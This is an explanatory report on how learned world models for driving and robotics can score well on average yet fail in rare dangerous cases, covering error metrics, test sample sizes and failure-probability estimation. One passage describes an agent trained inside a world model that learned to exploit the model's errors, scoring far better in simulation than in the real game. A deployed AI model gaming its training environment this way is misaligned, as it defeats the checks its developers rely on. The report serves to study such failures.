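# Safety risks of world models that are accurate on average but wrong in rare, high-stakes cases

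## World models and the decisions that rest on them

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, given its present state and an action. The environment may be a road, a warehouse, an operating theatre or a video game. Engineers fit the model to video, sensor logs, and records of what a machine did and what followed. They then use its predictions to choose a robot's next movement, train a driving system, or judge whether that system is safe enough to release. Many world models predict well on average but badly in a few situations where a mistake can kill or injure someone, and this report is about that weakness.

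In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, a psychologist who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. Researchers applied the idea to neural networks around 1990, and Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a game-playing agent entirely inside a learned model of its game. World models are now used outside games as well. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, describes how Wayve, a developer of self-driving software, uses one to generate scenes of emergency braking and sudden cut-ins, which it uses to train and test its driving systems. V-JEPA 2, a Meta model first trained on a large body of video, needed only 62 hours of robot data before it could plan how a robot arm should handle unfamiliar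 objects.

### One prediction, then a chain of them

At time $t$, the environment is in state $s_t$ and an agent takes action $a_t$. The environment then moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. A world model estimates this probability as $p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. The model assigns probabilities to a range of possible next states because the same action in the same state can have different results.

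A car or robot doesn't have access to the true state of the world, which includes every object, position and speed. It receives only observations, such as camera frames. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, therefore writes the model in two parts. An encoder compresses the history of observations and actions, $h_t$, into an internal state $z_t = e_\theta(h_t)$, and the second part makes predictions from $z_t$, so it can't use any information the encoder drops. The survey points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting how well the task will go but differ in the variable that determines whether an action is safe.

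A rollout is a sequence of predictions in which each predicted state is the input for the next. Suppose a car follows a lorry at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 30 metres behind. The lorry brakes to a stop, losing 5 metres per second every second, and the car begins to brake one second later. The car's world model predicts that hard braking will take 5 metres per second off its speed every second too. But there is water on the road, the car's tyres are worn, and the real figure is 3. (All these numbers are invented, and round for convenience.)

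| Seconds after the lorry brakes | Lorry's speed (m/s) | Car's speed, predicted (m/s) | Gap, predicted (m) | Car's speed, real (m/s) | Gap, real (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 27.5 | 20 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 17 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 17.5 | 14 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 12.5 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | collision | 0 |

In the rollout, the car stops 10 metres short of the stationary lorry. The real car hits the lorry after about 4.3 seconds, at 10 metres per second. The model makes the same braking error in every step, but its error in the gap grows from 1 to 4 to 9 metres because each step starts from the wrong speed and position left by the previous one. On a dry road with good tyres, the same rollout could have been accurate to the nearest metre.

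### Learned simulators, physics simulators, surrogates and digital twins

A world model is a learned simulator when engineers use it in place of an environment to train, test or plan for another system. A physics simulator does the same job with equations and rules that people wrote down. Either can be wrong about a wet road, but the physics simulator is easier to correct because it contains a friction coefficient that an engineer can look up, compare with a measurement and change. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that engineers can usually trace a mistake in a hand-written engine to its source, such as a wrong parameter, an omitted effect or a badly chosen solver setting. A mistake in a learned model has no single source like this because it is spread across all the weights.

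*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 papers that built world models and found only 6 with an interface for querying the state of objects or physical parameters while the model ran. It describes current models as samplers that reproduce visual patterns from their training data and do not solve for physical laws. The count covers only what the papers document, and most of the wider collection they come from is still preprints. A model without such an interface may still predict well, but when it goes wrong, it is much harder to find out why.

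A physics simulator is not automatically the safe choice. Its developers can include only what they know how to model, and building each environment by hand is slow, specialist work. These limits make learned simulators attractive.

The terms "surrogate" and "digital twin" overlap with these. A surrogate is a fast-running approximation of a computationally demanding simulator or of a real system. A world model can serve as one. *DreamTest* (2026), for example, uses a world model as a surrogate for the environment in which a trained agent is to be tested. A digital twin is tied to a particular physical thing. The definition in the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) requires that data from the physical counterpart keep updating the virtual one, and that information also flow back to inform decisions about the physical one. A model of one lorry could be a digital twin if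 its operator updates it from that lorry's own brake sensors and uses it to schedule repairs, but a general model of how lorries brake would not be. A digital twin may contain equations, a learned model, a surrogate or some mixture of these.

The same chapter distinguishes verification from validation, which people often confuse. Verification checks whether the code correctly solves the model's equations. Validation measures how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. The braking model above could pass any amount of verification, and only validation that included worn tyres on a wet road would have revealed the missing metres.

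### How a wrong prediction reaches the physical world

Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three uses of a world model: planning with it, training another system inside it, and evaluating another system inside it. How a wrong prediction comes to affect the physical world depends on the use.

In planning, the model runs while the machine operates. A planner proposes several sequences of actions, uses the model to predict the result of each, scores the results and acts on the best. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a robot that approaches an obstacle it can no longer see. If the model's internal state loses the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path, the planner picks that path, and a delay in execution may leave too little time to stop. They call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant part of the choice, such as which plan ranks first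 or how much margin it appears to have. For example, a model that overestimates braking deceleration by 2 m/s² may rank "keep following" above "slow down now", whereas an error about the lorry's colour would not affect any braking decision. The planner can often recover from a bad prediction as new observations arrive, but only while there is still enough road left to respond.

Engineers can instead use the world model to train a policy, the rule that maps what a machine observes to what it does. The world model generates imagined experience, and training adjusts the policy until it scores well in that experience. Engineers can then install the policy in a real machine without the world model. The policy keeps the behavior it learned from the model's errors, but there may be no predictions at run time to compare with reality.

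A 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber shows this clearly, though it is small and old. Their agent had to dodge fireballs in a video game, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. The world model had learned the game from 10,000 recordings of random play, and raising a setting called temperature made its predictions more random. At the lowest temperature they tried, the monsters in the model never fired. An agent trained there averaged 2,086 in the model but 193 in the real game, where random play averaged 210. An agent trained at a higher temperature averaged 918 in the model and 1,092 in the game. Of the five settings they compared, the lowest temperature gave the best score in the model and the worst in the game. *Physical AI*, published in October 2026, still lists learning to exploit the model's errors as a risk of training a policy this way, so the use of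 toy networks doesn't fully explain the result.

Evaluation inside the model involves no action in the physical world. The model sets up a situation, predicts what the tested system's behaviour would lead to, and classifies the outcome as a success or failure. This requires capabilities that training does not, so *DreamTest* had to adapt a standard world-model design to start an episode from a chosen configuration of the environment, imitate the trained agent's actions, and predict whether the episode would end in failure. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) also describes evaluation on board the robot, where models score candidate actions just before the robot takes one. In practice, this overlaps with planning.

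When a world model is used to evaluate a driving system before release, a wrong prediction can cause harm on the road if a person relies on it to approve the system. Missing a crash is much worse than predicting one that would not happen. Engineers lose some time to a false alarm, but they will probably discover the mistake when they investigate. If the model predicts a safe stop where the car would crash, the test passes and nobody has a reason to look again. Wang, Zhang and colleagues say the value of such a test depends on whether the evaluating model is sufficiently independent of the system under test and whether its simulated conditions cover those the system will meet.

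### Looking right and behaving right

It is easy to trust a world model for the wrong reason, because people judge simulated scenes by eye and many of the best-known models produce video. Zhang, Wald and colleagues call this the visual plausibility trap in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published in July 2026. Their account uses a scheme Li had proposed a month earlier, which divides world models by what they output.

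A renderer outputs observations, usually images or video, and its developers optimise it to look plausible. A simulator outputs the state of the world, meaning its geometry, its materials, and how things move and respond to force. A planner outputs actions. The brief's example of a renderer's output is a photorealistic picture of a new hospital wing, which helps an architect see the space but may not show how people or materials would behave in it. Li's example in the World Labs essay is a generated drone shot of a city that looks flawless from above, but whose buildings fall apart when somebody tries to drive through the streets.

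Tran reports that visual realism and physical understanding were essentially uncorrelated in Physics-IQ, a benchmark for video generators. The benchmark did not test action-driven world models, though Tran notes that the underlying architectures are similar. If the finding carries over to world models, more realistic video is no evidence of more accurate physics, and it may make physical errors harder for a reviewer to spot.

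Li co-founded World Labs, which makes a generator of explorable 3D scenes. The company announced in September 2026 that it was joining the chipmaker AMD, according to its *Research & Insights*. HAI discloses funding from Nvidia and Google. These ties are a reason for some caution about Li's claim that simulators are the most consequential of the three categories, but the distinction between looking right and behaving right does not depend on that claim.

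The categories also fit the definition of a world model imperfectly. A system that maps a camera image straight to a steering command is a planner in Li's sense, but it contains a world model only if something inside it predicts the command's effects. Single networks also increasingly do all three jobs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards should depend on the setting in which people use a model rather than on its category. This seems right for safety decisions, because a generated street that is harmless as an illustration can be dangerous as a braking test.

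The brief illustrates the danger with a car on a wet road. Suppose a world model understates the risk of skidding in rain. A vehicle trained in that model may learn to drive too fast in the wet, because doing so goes well in the model. When its developers test it in the same model, it scores well again for the same reason. Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), an interview with three of the brief's authors, sets the example in a simulated city and adds that the error emerges on the real road, possibly with fatal results. This can happen even with good graphics and careful engineers. The test has no information about wet roads that the training lacked, so it cannot reveal the error, however many miles are simulated. A friction measurement from a real wet road would help, and so might a simulator built from other data, provided it did not share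 the same gap.

A driving model may predict the next few seconds well on dry roads, in daylight and in normal traffic, which make up nearly all of any sample from ordinary roads. The same model may be badly wrong about standing water on a bend, a lorry that sheds its load, or a child who steps out from behind a van. Small errors in ordinary driving mostly cause discomfort or delay, but errors in these rare cases can kill people. A very small share of cases can therefore account for most of the harm while barely changing the model's average score. Whoever decides whether a car may rely on the model needs to know how wrong it is in those cases, and the average score won't show this.

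## What an average score says about rare failures

Suppose engineers compare a braking simulator's predictions with 100,000 measured stops. In 99,990 of them, the predicted stopping distance is off by 0.1 m. In the other ten, all on standing water, the real car needs 20 m more than the simulator predicted. (These numbers are invented too.)

The simplest summary is the mean error, which is the sum of the sizes of the errors divided by the number of tests:

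$$\frac{99{,}990 \times 0.1 + 10 \times 20}{100{,}000} = 0.102 \text{ m}$$

Without the ten bad tests, the average error would be 0.100 m instead of 0.102 m. Ten errors of 20 m each add only 2 mm to the average, and a slightly different batch of dry stops could easily change it by as much, so an engineer who sees 0.102 m has no reason to suspect a problem.

The root mean square (RMS) error is more sensitive. Engineers square each error, average the squares and take the square root:

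$$\sqrt{\frac{99{,}990 \times 0.1^2 + 10 \times 20^2}{100{,}000}} = 0.22 \text{ m}$$

Squaring makes an error of 20 m count 40,000 times as much as one of 0.1 m, so the ten bad tests account for 80% of the sum of squared errors and raise the score from 0.10 to 0.22 m. Someone who expected 0.10 m would notice the increase, but they could not tell from 0.22 m alone what kind of simulator produced it, because very different simulators share that score.

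| Errors in 100,000 tests | Mean error (m) | RMS error (m) | Average of worst 1% (m) | Average of worst 0.01% (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m in 99,990 tests, 20 m in 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 20 |
| 0.1 m in 95,960 tests, 1 m in 4,040 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.22 m in every test | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

By mean error, the simulator that is 20 m wrong on standing water is the best of the three.

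The last two columns give the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst given fraction of outcomes. To compute it for a fraction $\alpha$ of $n$ tests, sort the errors from largest to smallest, $e_{(1)} \ge e_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and average the first $\alpha n$ of them:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n} e_{(i)}$$

The worst 0.01% of 100,000 tests is ten tests, and their average error is 20 m. The worst 1% is 1,000 tests, of which 990 have an error of 0.1 m, so the average falls to 0.30 m. Measured on the worst 1%, the simulator with the 20 m errors looks better than the one whose errors never exceed 1 m. CVaR is an average over the worst cases, so it still dilutes a rare error if the chosen fraction is much larger than the share of cases where the error occurs.

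CVaR also needs enough data. In a set of 1,000 tests, the worst 0.01% is a tenth of one test, so only the largest error can be reported. CVaR computed on the size of the error also ignores its direction. Predicting a stopping distance 20 m too long causes a false alarm, while predicting one 20 m too short can leave a collision undetected. For a safety decision, it makes sense to count only errors in the dangerous direction and set the others to zero before sorting.

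### What the average guarantees

An RMS error does rule some things out. Suppose a fraction $q$ of cases has an error of at least $t$. Those cases alone contribute at least $q t^2$ to the mean squared error, so $q t^2$ can't exceed it. Rearranged, this is Chebyshev's inequality:

$$P(|e| \ge t) \le \frac{\mathrm{RMS}^2}{t^2}$$

If a simulator has an RMS error of 0.1 m, errors of 1 m or more occur in at most $0.1^2/1^2 = 1\%$ of cases, whatever the distribution of errors. That bound allows 100 such errors in 10,000 cases, so it cannot rule out a dangerous error that occurs once in 10,000. The RMS error alone cannot give a tighter bound, because a simulator that is exact in 99% of cases and off by 1 m in the rest has an RMS error of exactly 0.1 m.

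Lowering the bound on the frequency of 1 m errors to 1 in 10,000 would require an RMS error of 1 cm, and lowering it to 1 in a million would require 1 mm. Few braking models will ever match real roads that closely, and measured stopping distances probably vary by more than that from one run to the next.

A higher power than the square puts more weight on rare, large errors. If engineers average the fourth powers and take the fourth root, the simulator with ten bad tests scores 2.0 m, and as the power rises further, the score approaches its largest error, 20 m. For this simulator, the corresponding inequality, $P(|e| \ge t) \le (\text{score}/t)^4$, is tighter than Chebyshev's only for errors above about 18 m. It gives no useful limit on how often errors of 1 m or more occur, whereas Chebyshev's limits them to 5% of cases. The fourth-power score also depends almost entirely on a handful of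 tests, and it is useless if the test set doesn't include them.

The guarantee also covers only the mix of cases that the engineers tested. Suppose standing water appears in 1 stop in 10,000 during testing, but in 1 in 100 during a wet winter. The simulator is the same, but its mean error rises from 0.10 to 0.30 m and its RMS error from 0.22 to 2.0 m. If every kind of case is at most $W$ times as common in use as in testing, no probability can grow more than $W$-fold, so the engineers can keep the bound valid by multiplying it by $W$. Here $W$ is 100, so "at most 1%" becomes "at most 100%". If a condition that occurs in use is missing from the tests, no finite $W$ exists.

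A planner can also shift the mix of cases, because it chooses which actions to try out in its model and may concentrate on cases that the tests hardly touched. Aguilar Martín (2026) measured this in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, using a simulated cart whose model left out a wall. About 2% of the planner's queries fell in the region where the acceptance test was provably informative.

### From prediction error to failure probability

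The size of an error does not determine whether it is dangerous. An error of 20 m is harmless if the car has 60 m of free road, and one of 0.1 m matters if the car would stop 5 cm short of the lorry. Reliability engineers deal with this by means of a limit state function $g$, which assigns a number to every set of conditions $Z$ and is negative exactly when the system fails. For braking, $g$ could be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance the car needs to stop. The failure probability is then

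$$P_f = P(g(Z) < 0)$$

Finding $g$ for one set of conditions may take a real trial or hours of computing, so engineers often build a surrogate $\tilde g$, draw many conditions at random and count how often $\tilde g$ is negative. Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, argued that this method can give wrong results "no matter how accurate the surrogate model is". Li and Stinis (2015), in *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement*, repeated the claim and called the method fundamentally flawed. The claim rests on two counterexamples. If it holds without qualification, there is no point in setting an accuracy requirement for a world model that engineers will use this way.

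In the first example, $g(Z) = 0$ under all conditions. Since failure means $g < 0$, the true failure probability is 0. The surrogate $\tilde g(Z) = -1/N$ has an error of $1/N$ everywhere, which shrinks toward zero as $N$ grows. But $\tilde g$ is always negative, so the estimated failure probability is 1 for every $N$. With a surrogate that oscillates around zero, such as $\sin(kZ)/N$, the estimate is about 1/2.

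In the second example, $Z$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The function $g$ is −1 when $Z$ is negative and 0 when $Z$ is positive, so the true failure probability is 1/2. Li and Xiu approximate $g$ with polynomials. A polynomial can't reproduce the flat stretch at 0, so it oscillates around 0 there and is negative over roughly half the stretch. That adds about 1/4 to the estimated failure probability. The best straight line has an RMS error of 0.25 and gives an estimate of 0.83. The best cubic has an RMS error of 0.19 and gives 0.77. As the degree rises further, the RMS error tends to zero but the estimate settles near 3/4.

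### Whether any accuracy is enough

Both counterexamples put a positive probability on the boundary $g = 0$. In the first, every case lies on it, and in the second, half of them do. For a braking car, the second would mean that half of all stops end with the bumpers exactly touching. On the boundary, an error of the wrong sign turns a safe case into a failure however small the error is, so greater accuracy can't help.

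Physical margins usually vary continuously, so the probability of a margin of exactly zero is zero. But an engineer can accidentally give many cases a margin of exactly zero by defining $g$ as minus the speed of impact. Every safe stop then has $g = 0$, like the flat stretch in Li and Xiu's second example, and a learned model that predicts an impact at a thousandth of a metre per second will register a collision. Defining $g$ as the remaining gap avoids this.

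Where the boundary has zero probability, the estimate does converge to the truth, and the proof is short. For the surrogate to get the sign of $g$ wrong, either the true margin must lie within some distance $\tau$ of zero, or the surrogate's error must be larger than $\tau$. Writing $\tilde P_f$ for the estimate and applying Chebyshev's inequality to the second possibility gives

$$|\tilde P_f - P_f| \le P(|g| \le \tau) + \frac{\mathrm{RMS}^2}{\tau^2}$$

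Since $P(g = 0) = 0$, a small enough $\tau$ makes the first term as small as required. With $\tau$ fixed, a small enough RMS error does the same for the second.

Gao and Karniadakis (2026) use this argument in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* to work out how fast the error must shrink. If the probability that a margin is within $\tau$ of zero is at most proportional to $\tau^\kappa$, the share of cases with the wrong sign is at most proportional to $\mathrm{RMS}^{2\kappa/(\kappa+2)}$. When margins are spread smoothly across zero, $\kappa = 1$ and the exponent is 2/3. Reducing the RMS error by a factor of 1,000 then reduces this bound by a factor of only 100.

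Li and Xiu's claim is true in the sense that no single level of accuracy is enough for every system. If the margin is always 1 mm and the surrogate always predicts −1 mm, an error of only 2 mm gives an estimated failure probability of 1 when the true probability is 0. But the claim is false for any one system whose boundary has zero probability, because some level of accuracy is enough for that system. Their remedy, which runs the original system whenever the surrogate predicts a margin near zero, helps in both situations. An engineer still needs to know how accurate the surrogate must be, and rare failures often require much greater accuracy than an average score would suggest.

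### Small errors in the margin, large errors in the risk

Suppose a car's margin follows a normal distribution with a mean of 8 m and a standard deviation of 2 m. A collision requires a margin at least four standard deviations below the mean, which has a probability of 32 in a million. For the simulator with the ten bad tests, whose RMS error is 0.22 m, the best choice of $\tau$ in the inequality above is about 2.6 m. The inequality then guarantees that the estimated failure probability is within 1.1 percentage points of the truth. This error bound is about 340 times the failure probability itself.

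The inequality may be too pessimistic and the simulator may be fine, but its average score can't establish that. The simulator's estimates are 20 m too optimistic in 10 cases out of 100,000, and only about 3 cases in 100,000 are collisions. If the 10 bad cases include all the collisions, which is plausible when standing water causes both the errors and the collisions, the simulator may report no collisions at all and still have a mean error of 0.102 m.

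An error that is the same everywhere does less damage, but still a lot. If the simulator overstates every margin by 0.1 m, it predicts 26 collisions per million instead of 32. At 0.5 m it predicts 11, and at 1 m only 3. With an overstatement of 0.5 m, the simulator misses two thirds of this car's collisions, but it would miss only a third for a car with a mean margin of 2 m and the same spread, which would collide in 16% of cases. The rarer the failure, the further it lies in the tail of the distribution, where a small shift changes the probability by a large factor.

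The safer car's estimate has an absolute error of only 21 in a million. Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* that absolute error is of limited interest because failure probabilities are usually small themselves. They prove that if the margin depends linearly on normally distributed inputs, the relative error in the failure probability is at most proportional to the model's largest error, once that error is small enough. They also show that, more generally, the absolute error is at most the probability that the true margin is no further from zero than the model's largest error.

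Both results require a limit on the largest error. Wagner and colleagues study numerical solutions of physical equations, where an engineer can often reduce that error predictably by using a finer grid. Learned models rarely have a comparable method, and the largest error found in testing is only a lower limit on the largest error the model can make.

Gao and Karniadakis's experiments show how large the relative errors can be in practice. They trained small neural networks as surrogates on four problems with known or carefully computed failure probabilities. Three concern heat or diffusion and have 100 random inputs each. One version of the method added training cases picked at random from a pool, while the other added cases that were close to the surrogate's predicted failure boundary and different from one another. Both versions were allowed a similar number of computationally demanding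 evaluations, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

| Problem | Failures per million | Estimate, random cases | Estimate, cases near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, four ways to fail | 1.21 | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| Diffusion | 139 | 109 | 135 |
| Heating over time | 59.3 | 22 | 58.6 |
| Steady heat conduction | 76.3 | 43.9 | 75.7 |

When trained on random cases, the surrogate underestimated the risk every time, by 22% to 63%. The pool already over-represented cases towards the failure region, so a surrogate trained only on ordinary conditions might well have done worse. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) similarly states, more generally, that too few or badly placed samples lead to biased failure probabilities.

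On the diffusion problem, Gao and Karniadakis also tried an older type of surrogate that estimates its own uncertainty. After 220 evaluations it was good enough by its standard stopping rule, yet it estimated the failure probability as exactly zero. The comparison is a little unfair, because the neural networks had also learned from 512 initial evaluations that all 50 runs shared. Gao and Karniadakis were also testing their own method, on equations much simpler than traffic. Still, the result is a useful warning, because the surrogate missed every failure and its uncertainty estimate gave no sign of this.

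### How many tests it takes to meet a rare error

Suppose the engineers had measured only 1,000 stops instead of 100,000. The simulator is badly wrong in 1 stop in 10,000, so there is a 90% chance that the sample would contain none of these stops. If so, the mean error, the RMS error and the CVaR for every fraction would all be exactly 0.1 m. An otherwise identical simulator with no fault on standing water would get the same scores. Aguilar Martín proves more generally that if two models differ only in cases missing from the sample, no score computed from their predictions on that sample can rank the correct one higher.

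The 90% comes from a simple formula. Let $r$ be the probability that one test includes the rare event. The test misses it with probability $1 - r$. If the $N$ tests are independent, the probabilities multiply, and

$$P(\text{all } N \text{ tests miss}) = (1 - r)^N$$

For an event with $r = 1/1{,}000$, it is tempting to think that 1,000 tests should be about enough. They miss it with probability $0.999^{1{,}000} = 0.37$. To have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the engineers need $0.999^N \le 0.05$, which gives

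$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} = 2{,}994.2$$

or 2,995 tests. For an event of 1 in 10,000 they need 29,956.

The same formula also works backwards. Suppose the engineers have run $N$ independent tests without seeing the event, and want to know how common it could still be. They look for the value of $r$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance, so they solve $(1-r)^N = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $N \ln(1-r) = \ln 0.05 = -2.996$. For small $r$, $\ln(1-r)$ is very close to $-r$, and therefore

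$$r \approx \frac{2.996}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

According to the rule of three, after N tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/N. For 1,000 tests, this gives 3 in 1,000, while the exact figure is 2.99 in 1,000. The approximation always errs on the cautious side. Supporting a claim of "less than 1 in 10,000" takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and "less than one in a million" takes about three million. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/N. If one test fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/N, and engineers can't keep the old limit by explaining the failure away.

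The 95% means that if the true failure probability were above the limit, the tests would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the true probability has a 95% chance of being below the limit. A clean record is also compatible with a failure probability of zero, so the rule gives only an upper limit, not an estimate. Li and Xiu cite a rule of thumb that a reasonably accurate estimate needs at least ten observed failures, which means around 100,000 tests for a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Even then, chance alone typically moves the estimate by about a third.

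All these figures assume that the tests are independent, and road tests often aren't. Imagine that the engineers make 100 stops a day for ten days, and that the track has standing water on one day in 1,000. Each stop has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wet, just as before. But on any given day either all the stops are wet or none are, so the 1,000 stops amount to ten independent tests. The chance that they miss the water entirely is $0.999^{10}$, or 99%, where the formula with $N = 1{,}000$ would give 37%. Aguilar Martín gives the version that holds without independence,

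$$P(\text{all } N \text{ tests miss}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - r_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the probability that test $i$ includes the event, given that all the earlier tests missed it. After a dry first stop, the chance of water in the second stop of the same day is zero, which is why the other 99 stops add nothing. In practice the $r_i$ are hard to know. The number of different days, roads, vehicles and drivers is usually a better guide to the value of a test programme than the number of miles or video frames.

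A system also usually faces more than one rare hazard. If twenty hazards each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and occur independently, 2,995 tests have a 95% chance of including any particular one. The chance that the tests include all twenty is about $0.95^{20}$, or 36%.

Finally, the training data may also have lacked the event. Suppose a world model gets standing water wrong whenever its training data contain none, and that this error makes it fail any acceptance test that includes standing water. Aguilar Martín shows that if the training and test sets are independent, the probability that both miss the event is $(1-r)^{N_{\text{train}} + N_{\text{test}}}$. With $r = 1/1{,}000$ and 1,000 cases in each set, that is 13.5%. If the engineers instead test the model on its training data, the probability stays at 37%, because the test can't include anything the training data lacked.

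## How learned models come to be wrong in rare cases

Several problems can make a world model predict a vehicle's stops on standing water badly. Its training data may contain no such stops, or only a few that training blended with thousands of dry ones. The model may have learned to judge grip from something that usually goes with it, such as how dark the road looks. A small error may have grown over a long rollout, or a planner may have picked the one manoeuvre that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. Engineers need to know which of these happened, because more data fixes some of them and does little for others.

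### The event is missing from the data

Most driving logs come from people who drive well, so they cover many roads but very few bad actions, such as steering into a barrier. Training fits the model to the cases in the logs, and its predictions for other cases are extrapolations. If nearly every training clip ends with the car still in its lane, the model will probably predict that the car stays in its lane, even when the steering command would take it out.

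*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) showed this failure in earlier driving models. When given a steering command that should have taken the car off the road, a model called Vista predicted video that did not follow the command. This error is dangerous because a planner or an evaluator would conclude that the manoeuvre was harmless.

Yang and colleagues trained their own model, ReSim, on real driving plus clips from CARLA, a physics simulator for driving. In part of the CARLA data, a program picked the steering and speed at random, so the car did things that no sensible driver would do. CARLA supplied 88,000 clips of 4.9 seconds each, about 2% of the training data. Yang and colleagues then told each model to follow a given path and measured how far the path in the predicted video deviated from it. On 540 clips from a real-world dataset that ReSim had not trained on, the deviation was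 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim trained without the simulator clips, and 0.86 for ReSim trained with them. Real video scores 0.58 on the same measure, so adding the simulator clips closed about half of the gap between ReSim and real video.

But those 540 paths were ordinary human driving. There are no real recordings of the dangerous actions for comparison, so Yang and colleagues asked people to vote on which model's video looked more realistic and followed the commanded path better. ReSim won clearly. Viewers can tell whether the car left the road as commanded, but not whether a real car would have skidded sooner or hit the barrier harder. ReSim also learned about the results of dangerous actions from CARLA, so it probably shares CARLA's mistakes.

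Another experiment used ReSim's predictions to choose between two driving policies in 300 difficult scenes where one policy failed and the other succeeded. The choices scored 74.1 when ReSim's training data included the simulator clips and 69.7 when it didn't. Averaging the two policies' outputs scored 66.8, and always choosing correctly would have scored 94.2. Even with the clips, the model chose wrongly in many of the scenes.

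Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied hallucination across 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking machines and video games. A hallucination here is a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what the environment would really do. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and found that its hallucinations were concentrated in states that were rare in the training data.

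Before predicting anything, the model must compress each camera image and be able to reconstruct it. On the ten tasks left out of training, the squared error of its reconstructions was more than 100 times as large as on ten of the training tasks, where the reconstructions matched the originals well. In an unfamiliar maze, for example, the model may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze from its training data. Every later prediction is then about the wrong maze, even if the model has learned accurately how things move.

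Retraining on fifty recordings of each new task was enough to make the redrawn images nearly as good as those for familiar tasks. Retraining only the part that predicts movement hardly helped, because the error arose before that part. The variety of the recordings also mattered. Hansen and Wang had a planner perform the new tasks using each retrained model, and scored the results from 0 to 1. The planner scored 0.16 when the model was retrained on fifty recordings of the machine doing nothing, and 0.36 when it was retrained on fifty recordings of a person playing.

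Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is inherently a problem of data coverage. Their experiments support this for the failures they studied, but they measured average image quality and task scores, not rare accidents. They also say it is unknown whether the findings apply to much larger models or real robots.

One sign of missing data is a prediction that barely depends on the action. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions among recordings. If the model's error hardly rises, the model is predicting the usual continuation of the video regardless of the actions. They also built three warning signals that need no ground truth. These measure whether a predicted state stays the same after being turned into an image and back, whether the prediction stabilizes as the model generates it, and whether repeated predictions agree. Each signal's correlation with rollout quality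 had an absolute value of about 0.80. But the 9,000 test sequences came from the 200 training tasks, so this result is weak evidence of how the signals respond to an event that was entirely absent from the training data.

### Training on squared error predicts the mean

A model can also be wrong about an event that its data contain in the right proportion. Suppose a robot pushes a box along a shelf. In 1% of cases the box catches on something the camera can't see and the force reaches 100 newtons. Otherwise the force is close to 0. If the model must predict a single number $c$, its expected squared error is

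$$0.01\,(100-c)^2 + 0.99\,c^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $c = 1$, which is the mean. The model with the lowest possible squared error therefore predicts a force of 1 newton every time, although the real force is never 1 newton. Its mean squared error is 99, compared with 100 for a model that always predicts 0, so accounting for the rare event reduces the error by only 1%. If training uses absolute error instead, the best prediction is the median, which is 0, and the rare event has no effect on the prediction.

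A forecast of 1 newton correctly gives the average force, but it is wrong for a planner that rejects any push above 50 newtons, because the planner will never reject one. Averaging causes the same problem with positions. If a cyclist ahead is equally likely to go left or right around a traffic island, the mean prediction puts the cyclist on the island and shows both lanes as clear. When the model then uses this position as the input to its next prediction, it starts from a situation that its training data probably never contained.

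More recordings of the same kind do not help, because $c = 1$ is what the model would predict with unlimited data. A sensor that detects the obstruction might help, because the model could then predict 100 newtons when the obstruction is present and 0 when it is absent. Without such a sensor, the model has to predict a distribution, so that it can assign a 1% probability to 100 newtons.

Modern video models such as ReSim also train on a squared error, but they learn to remove noise from a noisy version of the future. To generate a video, the model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, and different starting noise can lead to different futures. This makes blending less of a problem, but each video shows only one possible future. If a planner samples 20 futures for a push, there is an 82% chance that none of them contains the 1% event, even if the model's probabilities are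 perfect.

When a model averages over possible outcomes, its predictions vary less than reality. In the example, the real force has a standard deviation of about 10 newtons, while the predicted force is constant. An engineer can check for this problem by comparing the largest predicted values with the largest measured ones over the same cases. In video, averaging produces blur or half-transparent objects. Weather models trained on squared error can smooth out extremes for the same reason.

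### The model learns a shortcut

Training favours any pattern that predicts well on the training cases, whether or not it reflects how the world works. If wet roads in the data are nearly always dark, a model that predicts grip from the road's darkness will score almost as well as one that uses its wetness. But it will overestimate the grip on a wet road that is bright with reflected sunlight.

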